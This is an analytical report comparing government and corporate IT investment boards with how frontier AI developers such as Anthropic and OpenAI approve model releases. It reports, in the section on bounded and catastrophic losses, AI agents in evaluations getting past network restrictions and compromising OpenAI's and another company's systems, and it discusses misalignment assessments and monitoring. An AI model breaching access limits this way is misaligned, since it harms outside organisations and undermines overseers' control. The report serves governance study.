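# IT governance bodies as a model for approving frontier AI releases

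## What is being compared, and why?

Large organisations such as banks, manufacturers and government departments have long had formal ways of deciding which computer systems to pay for. Committees and boards of senior people make the decision, and auditors later check what the money achieved. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models now face similar decisions every few months about whether to let their own staff use a new model and whether to let everyone else use it. Their procedures for this are new, and the first dates from September 2023. This report compares the two approaches to find out what AI companies could borrow from the older bodies and where borrowing would be a mistake.

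### How organisations govern IT

IT governance is the set of rules on who makes decisions about information technology and who answers for them. *Don't Just Lead, Govern* (Weill, 2004), a study of 256 enterprises in 23 countries, distinguishes it from management, which includes choosing a particular system. Governance determines who gets to choose, who gives advice first, and how those people account for the outcome. The written rules, called decision rights, set out who may propose, advise on, approve, veto or override a decision. Weill took finance as his model, where a chief financial officer designs the rules on who may spend what but does not sign every cheque.

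An imaginary bank has a twenty-year-old payments system that its head of payments wants to replace. The head of payments writes a business case, a document that weighs the project's expected benefits (fewer failed transfers, cheaper maintenance) against its costs and risks. The case goes to the bank's investment review board, a body of executives that selects IT projects, monitors them and can stop them. The board agrees to pay for one year of work. The end of that year is a gate, a point at which work may not continue until a named person or body approves it. The board reviews what the supplier has delivered and either pays for the next stage or closes the project.

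Meanwhile the fraud team wants the same forty engineers for other work. The steering committee, a standing group of senior managers that sets priorities for IT work and settles disputes over it, decides who gets them. Georgia Technology Authority's *Define the IT Processes, Organization and Relationships*, a standard for the US state of Georgia, puts both business and IT staff on such committees so that neither side sets the priorities alone. Two years after the switch, people with no stake in the project carry out a performance audit to examine whether it achieved its purpose economically and effectively, and they may well find that transfers fail as often as before.

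Real organisations mix these roles. At State Street, the American financial firm that Weill uses as his main case, one executive committee made the large IT decisions, and the head of IT sat on it as an equal of the chief operating officer and the business-unit leaders. US federal agencies follow a more elaborate scheme for selecting, controlling and evaluating investments. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, set out this scheme in *Information Technology Investment Management* (2004).

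### Frontier models and their release

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. People disagree about how to decide which models qualify. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) goes by capability and sets no fixed threshold, since the frontier shifts with technical progress and with the tools and permissions a model has. A computation threshold suits a statute because developers can estimate computation before training starts. But computation is a poor guide to what the finished model can do, which someone approving a release needs to know.

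Approval can cover internal deployment or external release. Internal deployment is use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. External release makes the model available to customers or the public. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that developers will always use their most advanced systems internally first, and may never release some of them. The internal version can also differ from the public one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that staff can sometimes change a model's instructions, adjust its behavioural guidelines or connect it to other tools. Many writers use "deployment" for both internal use and external release, but in the California law "deploy" means giving a third party access to a model, and separate clauses cover internal use.

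A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits the gravest risks of its models. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the research organisation METR counted twelve companies with such policies and found capability thresholds in nine of them. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. One of OpenAI's is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Under the California law, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and comply with it.

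Some proposals would also have the builders write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Unlike a business case, which can succeed on the size of the benefits, a safety case has to show that the danger is acceptably low however much the product might earn. Reactor designers in the United States, for instance, must show that large core meltdowns are expected less than once in 10,000 years. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which recommends safety cases for a government-led AI project, concedes that nobody could yet write a full one for models significantly more advanced than those of the time.

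### What the two decisions have in common

Executives at a bank cannot read the code of the payments system they are asked to approve. The system is costly and uncertain, and they rely on the advice of people who understand it better and want it launched. Directors and executives of an AI company are in much the same position when they decide whether to release a frontier model.

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that non-executive directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they would like to hear. Below the board, the people who build a model often also run its evaluations, and they have strong reasons to want it released quickly. Since a pause would be extremely expensive, everyone involved has an incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive,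 Sam Altman, in 2023, reportedly because members felt he had withheld important information from them. Schuett warns that many details of that case are not public, and it is hard to know what better reporting would have changed.

IT governance is largely a response to this kind of dependence, and AI companies do seem to have too little of what it provides. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reviewed newer frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that these sometimes lack clear decision authority, which an IT governance specialist would specify first, as well as quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

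The comparison is limited even here, because better reporting from engineers to executives helps only with what the engineers know. Someone at the bank or its supplier can explain what the payments system does, but a frontier model's developers may not know what it can do. Schuett notes that dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and that developers have discovered some capabilities long after release.

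### Bounded losses and catastrophic ones

A cost-based risk is one whose worst outcome is a bounded loss, borne mostly by the organisation that makes the decision. If the payments project fails, the bank writes off perhaps $300 million, finds a new head of payments and keeps using the old system. Customers may have a weekend of missing transfers, but the bank can compensate them. Weill likewise judged IT governance by its benefits to the enterprise itself, scoring it on cost-effective use of IT, use of assets, revenue growth and business flexibility.

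A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large, possibly irreversible harm, borne mostly by people outside the organisation. The standard example is a model that gives expert help to a terrorist making a biological weapon. The company would suffer too, but the people killed would have had no part in the decision and no share in the revenue. The California law, whose full definition is in AGORA's text, defines the term more narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with such weapons, serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

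An organisation could lose more than a billion dollars of its own money on a failed IT project, and the risk would still be cost-based. The distinction depends on who bears the harm, whether it has a ceiling, and whether anyone can undo it. It applies to individual risks, so one launch can carry both kinds. A frontier release may fail commercially or need more servers than the company has, and an ordinary investment board could deal with either problem. Some IT projects, such as ambulance dispatch systems, do endanger outsiders, so the claim about IT can only be that losses are *normally* bounded.

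A frontier model can also harm outsiders before its release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026, in which AI agents in internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a separate company. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Anthropic then searched roughly 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and eventually found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. These incidents were not catastrophes on the definition above. But an IT board can usually treat testing as the safe part of a project, because a payments system under test does not break into other companies' systems.

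### Committees that approve other firms' AI

Most guidance on "AI governance committees" is about how an ordinary company or public body should adopt AI. Thomas (2026), in *The boardroom wants answers on AI. Are you ready?*, writes for executives of such organisations. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) proposes a hospital committee that checks new AI tools for regulatory approval, security and fit with existing systems, and that can suspend a tool when problems arise. The algorithm review boards in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024) are a little more relevant here because they combine technical and social review within one organisation. However, that paper covers AI and algorithms across organisations generally, rather than the release of frontier models.

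A hospital that rejects a diagnostic tool protects its own patients but leaves the tool on the market, while a frontier developer that rejects a release keeps the model from every customer. If the developer later regrets approving a release, it may be able to withdraw access, but it cannot undo what people have already done with the model. If it has published the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy, it cannot withdraw those either.

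### Earlier attempts at the comparison

Hardly anyone seems to have compared frontier AI release decisions with those of IT investment boards. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older mechanisms for stopping or checking a decision, from football referees to the annual testing of Britain's coinage. The list includes no IT steering committee or investment review board, and the closest entry is probably parliament's power to refuse money. Stix and colleagues looked for lessons in the rules for pathogens, pesticides, experimental aircraft and new drugs. Those rules are a sensible source of lessons about catastrophic risk, but they are less useful for understanding how executives inside a software company divide up a decision.

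The comparison therefore has to draw on two literatures that rarely overlap. Writers on IT have extended their ideas only to ordinary business use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence Governance for Businesses* (2020) adopts the standard IT division into structural, procedural and relational mechanisms and suggests an AI governance council. Writers on frontier AI have borrowed mainly from corporate governance, especially internal audit, a team inside the company that reports to the board on whether management's controls work. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) was an early example. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) adds the board-level risk or audit committee familiar from finance and listed companies, and the research agenda *Corporate governance for frontier AI labs* calls for committees with the power to prevent a deployment.

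The two literatures are closest on auditing. Schuett treats internal audits of AI as a branch of internal IT audit. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) judge that ordinary IT and security audit skills transfer well to the systems around a model, such as access controls, logging and incident response. But they think testing the model itself requires AI safety specialists, who are scarce.

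Companies have been slow to adopt even the familiar parts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found board-level risk committee oversight at three of twelve companies. That count is generous, because one of the three, Anthropic, scored 25% on this criterion and had no designated risk committee.

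## How does an IT investment board reach a decision?

The best-documented investment review boards are in the US federal government. Congress wrote much of the procedure into law, and its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), then published a long checklist for the boards. Federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on IT, according to GAO's *IT Portfolio Management* (2024). Companies review IT investments in much the same way, but with less paperwork, and publish far less about the process.

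The claims division of a hypothetical benefits agency wants a new system that will cost $10 million. The system has a 70% chance of working and saving the agency $20 million in staff time, and a 30% chance of saving nothing.

### The duty in law

The federal procedure dates from the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996, now codified in the U.S. Code title *Public Buildings, Property, and Works*. The Act requires the head of each agency to set up a process for selecting IT investments, managing them and evaluating their results. The process must include minimum criteria for taking on a project, including a numerical, risk-adjusted estimate of its net return. Senior managers must also get timely, independently verifiable information on the project's cost, quality and schedule, and on whether the system can do what the agency specified.

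The Act makes the head of the agency responsible for the process, and its list of what the process must contain does not include a board. GAO, and later the White House, told agencies to carry out this duty through boards.

The process also has to fit into the agency's budget, which gives the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending, power over it. OMB can recommend a cut in an agency's IT request, restrict money that Congress has already provided, or appoint someone else to handle the agency's IT contracts. Agencies report their IT investments to OMB every year, according to the CIO Council's *Capital Planning and Investment Control (CPIC)*. (A CIO, or chief information officer, is the executive in charge of an organisation's IT.) The claims system will therefore come up for funding again next year even if nothing has gone wrong.

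### Choosing the project

GAO divides the work into three phases called select, control and evaluate. In the select phase, the claims division writes its business case. The business case must describe the need as work to be done, such as settling a claim in ten days, not as a product the division would like to buy. It also names an executive sponsor and the people who will use the system.

The board then compares the proposal with competing ones on cost, benefit, schedule and risk, using criteria it set in advance. It can weight the criteria as it likes, so an agency with little experience of building systems might count technical risk more heavily than cost. It can also set a floor, such as a minimum rate of return. The scores produce a ranked list, but GAO treats the list as a starting point for the executives, who keep discretion over the final funding.

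GAO requires evidence that the executives judged some proposals less worthy than others and did not fund them. If a board has approved every proposal, they may all have deserved funding, but an auditor has no evidence that the board was selecting among them.

### Keeping it under control

Once work starts, the board reviews the project at set checkpoints and compares the results with the plan it approved. The project team runs the project, and GAO does not want the board to micromanage it.

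Suppose the claims project has spent $5 million but finished only $3 million worth of the planned work. Earned value, one of the techniques GAO describes, compares those two figures. The agency is getting 60 cents of work for each dollar it spends, and at that rate the whole system will cost about $16.7 million, or 67% more than the planned $10 million. GAO gives a cost more than 10% above plan as an example of a threshold for considering action.

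The board should now ignore the $5 million already spent, which it can't recover. Finishing will cost another $11.7 million. If the board still believes the project has a 70% chance of saving $20 million, the expected saving is $14 million and it should continue. If the delays have persuaded it that the odds are nearer 50%, the expected saving falls to $10 million and it should stop. GAO calls this repeated choice "reselection" and concedes that dropping a project can be one of the hardest steps to carry out.

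The board can also order corrections to a project. It must then track them until they are complete, and if they are substantial, GAO wants an independent review before the project's full funding is restored. The agency should write down in advance the conditions under which it would end a project. That seems wise, because it is hard to think clearly about stopping a project right after spending $5 million on it.

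All of this depends on the figure for finished work, which comes from people who want the project to continue. GAO therefore requires audit teams, quality assurance groups or outside contractors to verify the data. It also tells senior executives to reward staff for raising problems and to remove any incentive to hide them.

### Looking back at it

The evaluate phase centres on the post-implementation review, in which the organisation compares a finished project's costs and results with those projected in its business case. GAO suggests holding the review 6 to 18 months after the system goes into operation. Some benefits may not have appeared before then, and if the organisation waits longer, the people who remember why they made each choice may have left.

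A central group, such as a quality assurance team, often reviews projects under the board's direction. It collects figures on cost, schedule and performance, interviews users and managers, and re-examines the assumptions behind the original decision. GAO also wants agencies to review cancelled projects and a mix of successes and disappointments. An agency that reviewed only its failures would not learn whether the same mistakes had occurred in its successful projects.

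The review also tests how well the board selects projects. If the claims system saves $8 million when the division projected $20 million in its business case, the board needs to know whether the division was unlucky or consistently overestimates savings. GAO recognises that one project isn't enough to tell, so the agency has to pool the results of many reviews before it changes how it selects projects.

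### What the board itself needs

GAO specifies that the board's members are senior executives from both the IT side and the business side: the head of the agency or a deputy, the CIO, and the heads of business units and supporting units such as finance. The CIO may send another executive, but only one who can fully represent the technical criteria. GAO also suggests training in subjects such as capital budgeting and risk management for members who have never made investment decisions.

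An agency must set out the board's authority in a written guide that explains who decides what, at which points, and how the process connects with the budget and the strategic plan. Large agencies have several boards, and the guide must divide decisions among them without gaps or overlaps, usually by cost. In GAO's example, the lowest departmental level handles investments with lifetime costs below $100,000, and the top board handles those above $100 million. The claims system would go to a board between those levels.

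Projects are easy to sort by cost because each one has an estimate, but cost is a crude measure of what could go wrong. A $90,000 change to the program that calculates payments could do more damage than a $5 million order of laptops. GAO therefore also lets agencies sort projects by risk, number of users or stage of development, and it expects the top board to be involved in any high-risk project, whatever its cost.

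A board's written authority has little effect if managers ignore it. GAO warns that conflicting priorities may keep a board's decisions from being carried out, and it requires controls to ensure that managers follow them. Upper management and the board must also agree on a written description of their relationship.

### Five stages of maturity

Few agencies do all of this, and GAO wrote its 2004 framework partly to grade them. The framework arranges thirteen processes in stages.

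| Stage | What an agency at this stage does |
|---|---|
| 1. Creating investment awareness | Picks projects ad hoc, so that success depends on exceptional effort by the team |
| 2. Building the investment foundation | Sets up a board, selects by fixed criteria and checks each project against its plan |
| 3. Developing a complete investment portfolio | Weighs all its projects against one another and reviews the finished ones |
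| 4. Improving the investment process | Uses the lessons of many reviews to change how it selects, and retires systems of low value |
| 5. Leveraging information technology for strategic outcomes | Compares its process with the best elsewhere and looks for technology that could change how it works |

The stages are cumulative, so an agency that performs some Stage 3 practices but has gaps in Stage 2 is not at Stage 3. Even a Stage 1 agency usually has some way of choosing projects, but it tends to fund those already under way at last year's budget, plus or minus a little, regardless of what they have delivered.

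Most of the agencies GAO had evaluated by 2004 were still at Stage 2. GAO had seen so few organisations at Stages 4 and 5 that it left its description of those stages almost unchanged from the 2000 draft. That description is therefore closer to informed advice than its description of the lower stages, which draws on a fair amount of observation.

### What FITARA gave the CIO

A board spreads responsibility among its members, so it can be hard to find anyone who answers for the result. Federal News Network's *OMB seeks to once again empower agency CIOs* (2026) traces efforts to strengthen agency CIOs back to the 1996 Act. The most forceful was the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA) of 2014.

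Under the U.S. Code, the CIO of a large civilian agency must approve the agency's IT budget request. The agency also needs the CIO's review and approval before it signs an IT contract or asks to move IT money from one purpose to another. The CIO can delegate contract approval only for smaller investments, and only to a direct report. Each year the CIO reviews the whole IT portfolio with the agency's chief operating officer or deputy head and an OMB official.

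Under FITARA, an agency may still approve contracts through its usual governance bodies, provided that the CIO is a full participant. The CIO Council's *Handbook Roles and Responsibilities* gives the CIO a seat on any investment board with purview over IT. It is unclear whether this leaves the CIO with a veto. The basic rule appears to give the CIO one, but the other members of a board can presumably outvote the CIO.

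The other important change was a timetable for projects in trouble. Each CIO rates the risk of the agency's major investments on a scale from 1 (the riskiest) to 5. The U.S. Code requires a review of any investment rated high risk for four quarters in a row. The CIO and the project's manager must identify the root causes, how fixable they are, and how likely the project is to succeed, and OMB must send the results to Congress. If the investment is still rated high risk a year after the review, OMB must deny it further development money until the CIO determines that the agency has addressed the root causes and can deliver the remaining work as planned.

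The legal cutoff of funding is the nearest thing in the federal system to an automatic stop, but it is slow. The claims system could stay at high risk for two years before losing its money. OMB's 2015 guidance was stricter and called for a review after three months. In that review, called a TechStat, the CIO and other agency leaders meet for one hour to go through the evidence.

The funding stop also depends on the judgement of one person, the CIO, whose rating starts the countdown to it and who decides when funding can resume. That makes sense if the CIO is independent of the project, but less so if the CIO championed it. And the rule works only if OMB applies it, but GAO found in 2024 that OMB was not doing so.

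The Department of Defense is exempt from the funding stop, and its CIO only makes recommendations on the budget request. These rules do not cover programmes funded entirely from intelligence budgets.

In a March 2026 memorandum, *Reinforcing Transparency, Accountability, and Oversight of Federal Technology*, OMB director Vought (2026) restated the rule that CIOs must approve contracts and told them to report to OMB each month on those they had personally approved. The sixth report, due on 10 October 2026, was to be the last unless OMB extended the scheme. It is not encouraging that OMB felt the need to restate a legal requirement more than eleven years after Congress passed it.

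### How companies divide the decision

No statute requires a manufacturer or a bank to have an investment review board, so companies have more freedom to choose who decides. Weill divides IT governance into five decisions. Three set the general direction: the principles for using IT, the architecture (the technical rules every system must follow), and the infrastructure the whole company shares. The other two are which applications the business needs and how much to invest in which projects.

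For each decision, Weill sorts the possible holders of the decision right into six types with political names:

- In a business monarchy, senior business executives decide for the whole company.
- In an IT monarchy, IT executives do.
- In a feudal arrangement, each business unit decides for itself.
- In a federal one, the centre and the business units decide together, with or without IT executives.
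- In a duopoly, IT executives and one business group have to agree.
- In an anarchy, each user decides alone.

A company can use different types for different decisions. At UPS, a committee of senior IT managers made the strategic choices about architecture. DuPont separated proposing from approving. A group from all its regions and business units proposed architecture rules, and a smaller team of senior IT managers checked that the rules made sense for the business and enforced them. At State Street, the financial firm from Weill's main case, the executive committee decided on investment after getting input from the CIO's direct reports, the business units and the central IT budget process. The committee also had a system that tracked where the firm was using its IT staff and equipment.

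Weill thinks the federal type is probably the hardest to run, because business unit leaders and enterprise leaders often want different things. Weill and Ross, in *Decision-making processes and IT governance*, give an example from UPS in about 2000. The regional head for Eastern Europe wanted to give drivers a device other than the company's standard handheld, and could show that it would be cheaper and good enough for that market. UPS sent such requests through a process for reviewing exceptions to its standards. The regional head was probably right about Eastern Europe, but a second type of device has costs for the rest of the company that do not appear in a regional budget.

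Nobody has found an arrangement that suits every company. In Weill's research, the fastest-growing firms tended to leave more decisions to the business units, while the most profitable ones centralised more. A later account of the research, MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Matrixed Approach to Designing IT Governance*, reports that on average only one in three senior managers knew how their company governed IT. It also found that companies with effective governance changed some part of it about once a year, while those with less effective governance made changes up to three times a year. The frequent changes could have made governance less effective, or they could have been attempts to improve it.

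Steering committees usually have the same kinds of members as the federal boards. The 2007 edition of COBIT, a widely used set of guidance on controlling IT, recommended a similar committee of executive, business and IT managers to rank investments, track projects and settle conflicts over resources. Steering committees differ from investment review boards mostly in emphasis, and in a smaller company one group may well do both jobs.

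The two standards that companies most often cite are COBIT and ISO/IEC 38500, and COBIT is the more detailed. Weill describes its 2000 edition as heavily focused on implementation and control, with 34 IT processes, control objectives, audit guidelines and its own five-stage maturity model. The 2019 edition lists 40 objectives and separates governance from management. ISO/IEC 38500, first published in 2008, is much shorter and is addressed to directors. Under it, directors evaluate, direct and monitor the use of IT, and they choose which committees and gates to use. Following either standard does not guarantee that a company funds the right projects.

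### The arithmetic of a portfolio

The claims system has a 70% chance of saving $20 million, so its expected saving is $14 million. Subtracting the $10 million cost leaves an expected gain of $4 million. The actual result will be either a $10 million gain or a $10 million loss, and the 30% chance of a loss might well put off a manager whose career depended on the project.

A board can look at the matter more calmly because it funds many projects. Suppose it approves 20 of them, all with the same cost and odds, and all independent of one another. It spends $200 million and expects to get back $280 million. Ten successes would return exactly what it spent, so it loses money overall only if nine or fewer succeed. The chance of that comes from the binomial distribution:

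P(loss) = Σ (k = 0 to 9) C(20, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(20−k) ≈ 0.017

Here k is the number of successes, and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 20 projects succeed. Pooling the projects cuts the chance of an overall loss from 30% to about 2%, without making any individual project safer. On average six of the 20 will still fail, and a board that tried to avoid every failure would have to reject many good projects.

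Gates raise the expected gain further. Suppose each project spends $3 million on a first stage, after which a review stops every project that would fail. A failure then costs $3 million, and the expected gain per project rises from $4 million to $6.1 million (0.7 × $10 million − 0.3 × $3 million). If the review stops only half of the failures, the gain is still about $5 million. This supports GAO's advice to split projects into short modules that are useful even if the agency later abandons the rest.

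The 2% figure depends on four assumptions, the most basic of which is that no project can lose more than its $10 million. The worst possible result is therefore a loss of $200 million, which would happen only if all 20 projects failed, and the chance of that is about one in 29 billion. Losses from a release that carries a catastrophic risk have no such limit.

The failures also have to be independent. If all 20 projects rely on the same supplier, and succeed or fail with it, the board has a 30% chance of losing the whole $200 million. The expected gain is still $80 million, so a board that looked only at expected gains would miss this risk. GAO's advice to consider how projects affect one another partly protects against it.

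Someone must also be able to estimate the odds. If the true chance of success is 60% rather than 70%, the chance of an overall loss rises from 2% to about 13%. At 50%, the expected gain disappears and the chance of a loss is about 41%. An agency that has built many claims systems and kept its post-implementation reviews can make a reasonable estimate. For a new kind of project, the 70% reflects little more than the sponsor's confidence.

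Finally, the gains and losses must fall on the same organisation. Suppose each failed system also cost claimants $15 million through late and missing payments. Their expected loss would be $4.5 million per project, more than the agency's expected gain of $4 million. The business case would still show a gain of $4 million, because the claimants' losses are not in the agency's budget.

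## How do frontier AI companies decide to release a model?

Congress required federal agencies to have a process for choosing IT projects, but the instruction to set up boards came from others. Similarly, a 2025 California law requires large AI developers to review their risk assessments and safeguards when they decide whether to release a frontier model or use one extensively in-house. The law lets each company choose who makes that decision, and the companies have chosen differently.

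Outsiders can read the companies' release rules and the reports published at the end of the process, but not the minutes of the meetings, so they know a fair amount about what the companies have promised but much less about how the companies reached any particular decision.

### Anthropic's written procedure

Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that is much better at biology than its predecessors and wants to sell access to it. The rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July. They centre on a document called a Risk Report, which describes the dangers of the company's models, the safeguards against them and the risk that remains. The report must also explain whether the benefits to the world justify that risk. It goes through four steps:

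1. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and write the draft.
2. Colleagues look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outside experts for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release as a result.
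4. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who choose some of its directors.

The board and the trust learn of an ordinary approval after the two executives have given it. But they receive the internal comments as well as the finished report, so an engineer's objection can reach the board even if the chief executive disagreed with it.

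Anthropic had already committed to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer in the first version of its policy, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research organisation GovAI. The current policy has no rule for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. Since both must approve the report, either can presumably block it, though the officer would need courage to block a launch that the chief executive wanted.

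Anthropic may argue for releasing a risky model on the grounds that a competitor's model already poses a similar risk, such as helping someone with a biology degree make a dangerous pathogen. It calls this a marginal risk analysis. If the analysis plays a major role in the decision to release, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, so the two executives can't make the decision alone. However, the policy doesn't say who judges whether the role is "major", and that judgement probably falls first to the same two executives.

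The procedure also follows a schedule largely unrelated to launches. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so the biology model may well be ready between two reports. In that case, the Responsible Scaling Officer must still approve the release based on the company's risk assessments. If the model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company must publish an analysis of the new model when it is released. The policy applies the four steps to Risk Reports but not to these one-off analyses.

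Anthropic applies a lighter version of this process to internal deployment. If it determines that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly, either from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) or from automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. If it deployed such a model internally between two Risk Reports, the next report must explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

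The public gets a redacted version of each Risk Report. Anthropic must disclose every redaction and aims to give a brief reason for each. At least 200 employees get the complete text, and all staff with ordinary clearance get a version with minimal redactions. The policy requires an outside review only in certain cases, but the trust has been able to ask for one in other cases since April 2026, according to Anthropic's log of changes. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, so a citation without a version number is ambiguous.

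### How Anthropic has used the procedure

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives some idea of what the two executives are approving. Its argument about misalignment consists of eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. A third is that the company would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate the catastrophic harm if such misalignment existed. This is close to the structure of a safety case, although most of the likelihoods are given in words rather than numbers.

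The August report also covers a review before internal deployment, which the July policy does not spell out. It includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude may well find errors that people miss, but as Anthropic's own model it is far from an independent reviewer.

Whether Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been met can depend on whether executives are judging one model or the whole company. Anthropic treats the threshold as met if AI has doubled the pace of progress in AI capabilities, or if the company expects it to. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document on a model's tests and risks that a company publishes at release) was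 dated one day earlier. In it, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both findings can be true. However, the policy's strictest requirement for outside review applies to a *model* that crosses the threshold, so it is unclear whether the company-wide finding triggers that requirement.

Anthropic has also held models back. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, its chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. It had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

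News reports disagree about what Anthropic delayed and for how long. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports a six-week delay to a release. According to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports the release pause but doesn't give its length. TechCrunch's account of the six weeks seems more likely to be right, because the passage Johnson quotes from Amodei ties the release pause to better classifiers and gives no date.

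On any interpretation, the company gave up revenue for safety. That is better evidence of restraint than a clause in a policy, but weaker evidence about the procedure behind the decisions. Amodei attributes them to "we", and the news reports don't show whether the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed them, the board discussed them, or they came from Amodei himself. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the rules required these decisions or the chief executive happened to be cautious.

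The July procedure does not mention some of the people who now watch these decisions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a commitment to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Johnson gives METR, SecureBio and Accenture as examples. These evaluators may learn a great deal, but the July policy gives them no vote on a release. Anthropic publishes the trust's views separately, in a short commentary from the trustees at the end of its *Public Benefit Report* (2026).

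### OpenAI's advisory group

If OpenAI had trained the same biology model, its staff would write two reports. The Capabilities Report assesses whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, and the Safeguards Report describes the protections and how the company has checked that they work. Both would go to the Safety Advisory Group, a team of safety leaders from across the company.

The group judges how much risk remains and can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that "OpenAI Leadership" makes the final decision. The framework itself defines this term as the chief executive or a designee. That person can accept the remaining risk and can reject the group's advice, a power that critics have attacked.

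The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees the process. It can review decisions and demand information, and under the framework the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the board does not have to approve each release, and its directors, like Anthropic's in an ordinary case, can intervene only once they know of a reason to.

OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds, which require safeguards at different stages. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development. Waiting until the release decision to consider the safety of a Critical model would therefore violate the framework.

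OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic requires a vote of the board and the trust in a similar situation. OpenAI's summary of its framework mentions no such vote, so the main check is that a public announcement could embarrass the company.

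### What the May 2026 framework added

OpenAI (2026) published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May to explain how it meets the California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The new policy covers evidence and legal responsibility more than who decides.

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into tiers. A biology model would reach Tier 2 if it gave novices meaningful help with a known biological or chemical threat, and Tier 3 if it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a new tier. It then considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, and makes what it calls a holistic judgement. It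 has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

OpenAI also has to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. This is one of the better ideas in the policy, and it resembles GAO's advice to write down the conditions for ending a project before it is in trouble.

OpenAI records its risk assessment in a Model Report. For its most capable models, it decides every six months whether the report needs updating. For models under the EU's AI Act, it must update the report if it has good reason to think the case for accepting the risk has materially weakened. It also publishes details in system cards or other reports at launch. OpenAI says only that it "may" ask outside experts to contribute to the assessment.

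OpenAI acknowledges that its policy on harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, is unfinished. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That could be true, but it means this risk gets little scrutiny when the company decides whether to release a model.

The framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the European code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. The framework is less clear about who approves a model. A model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but the sentence doesn't name who approves it. OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for the details of deployment governance.

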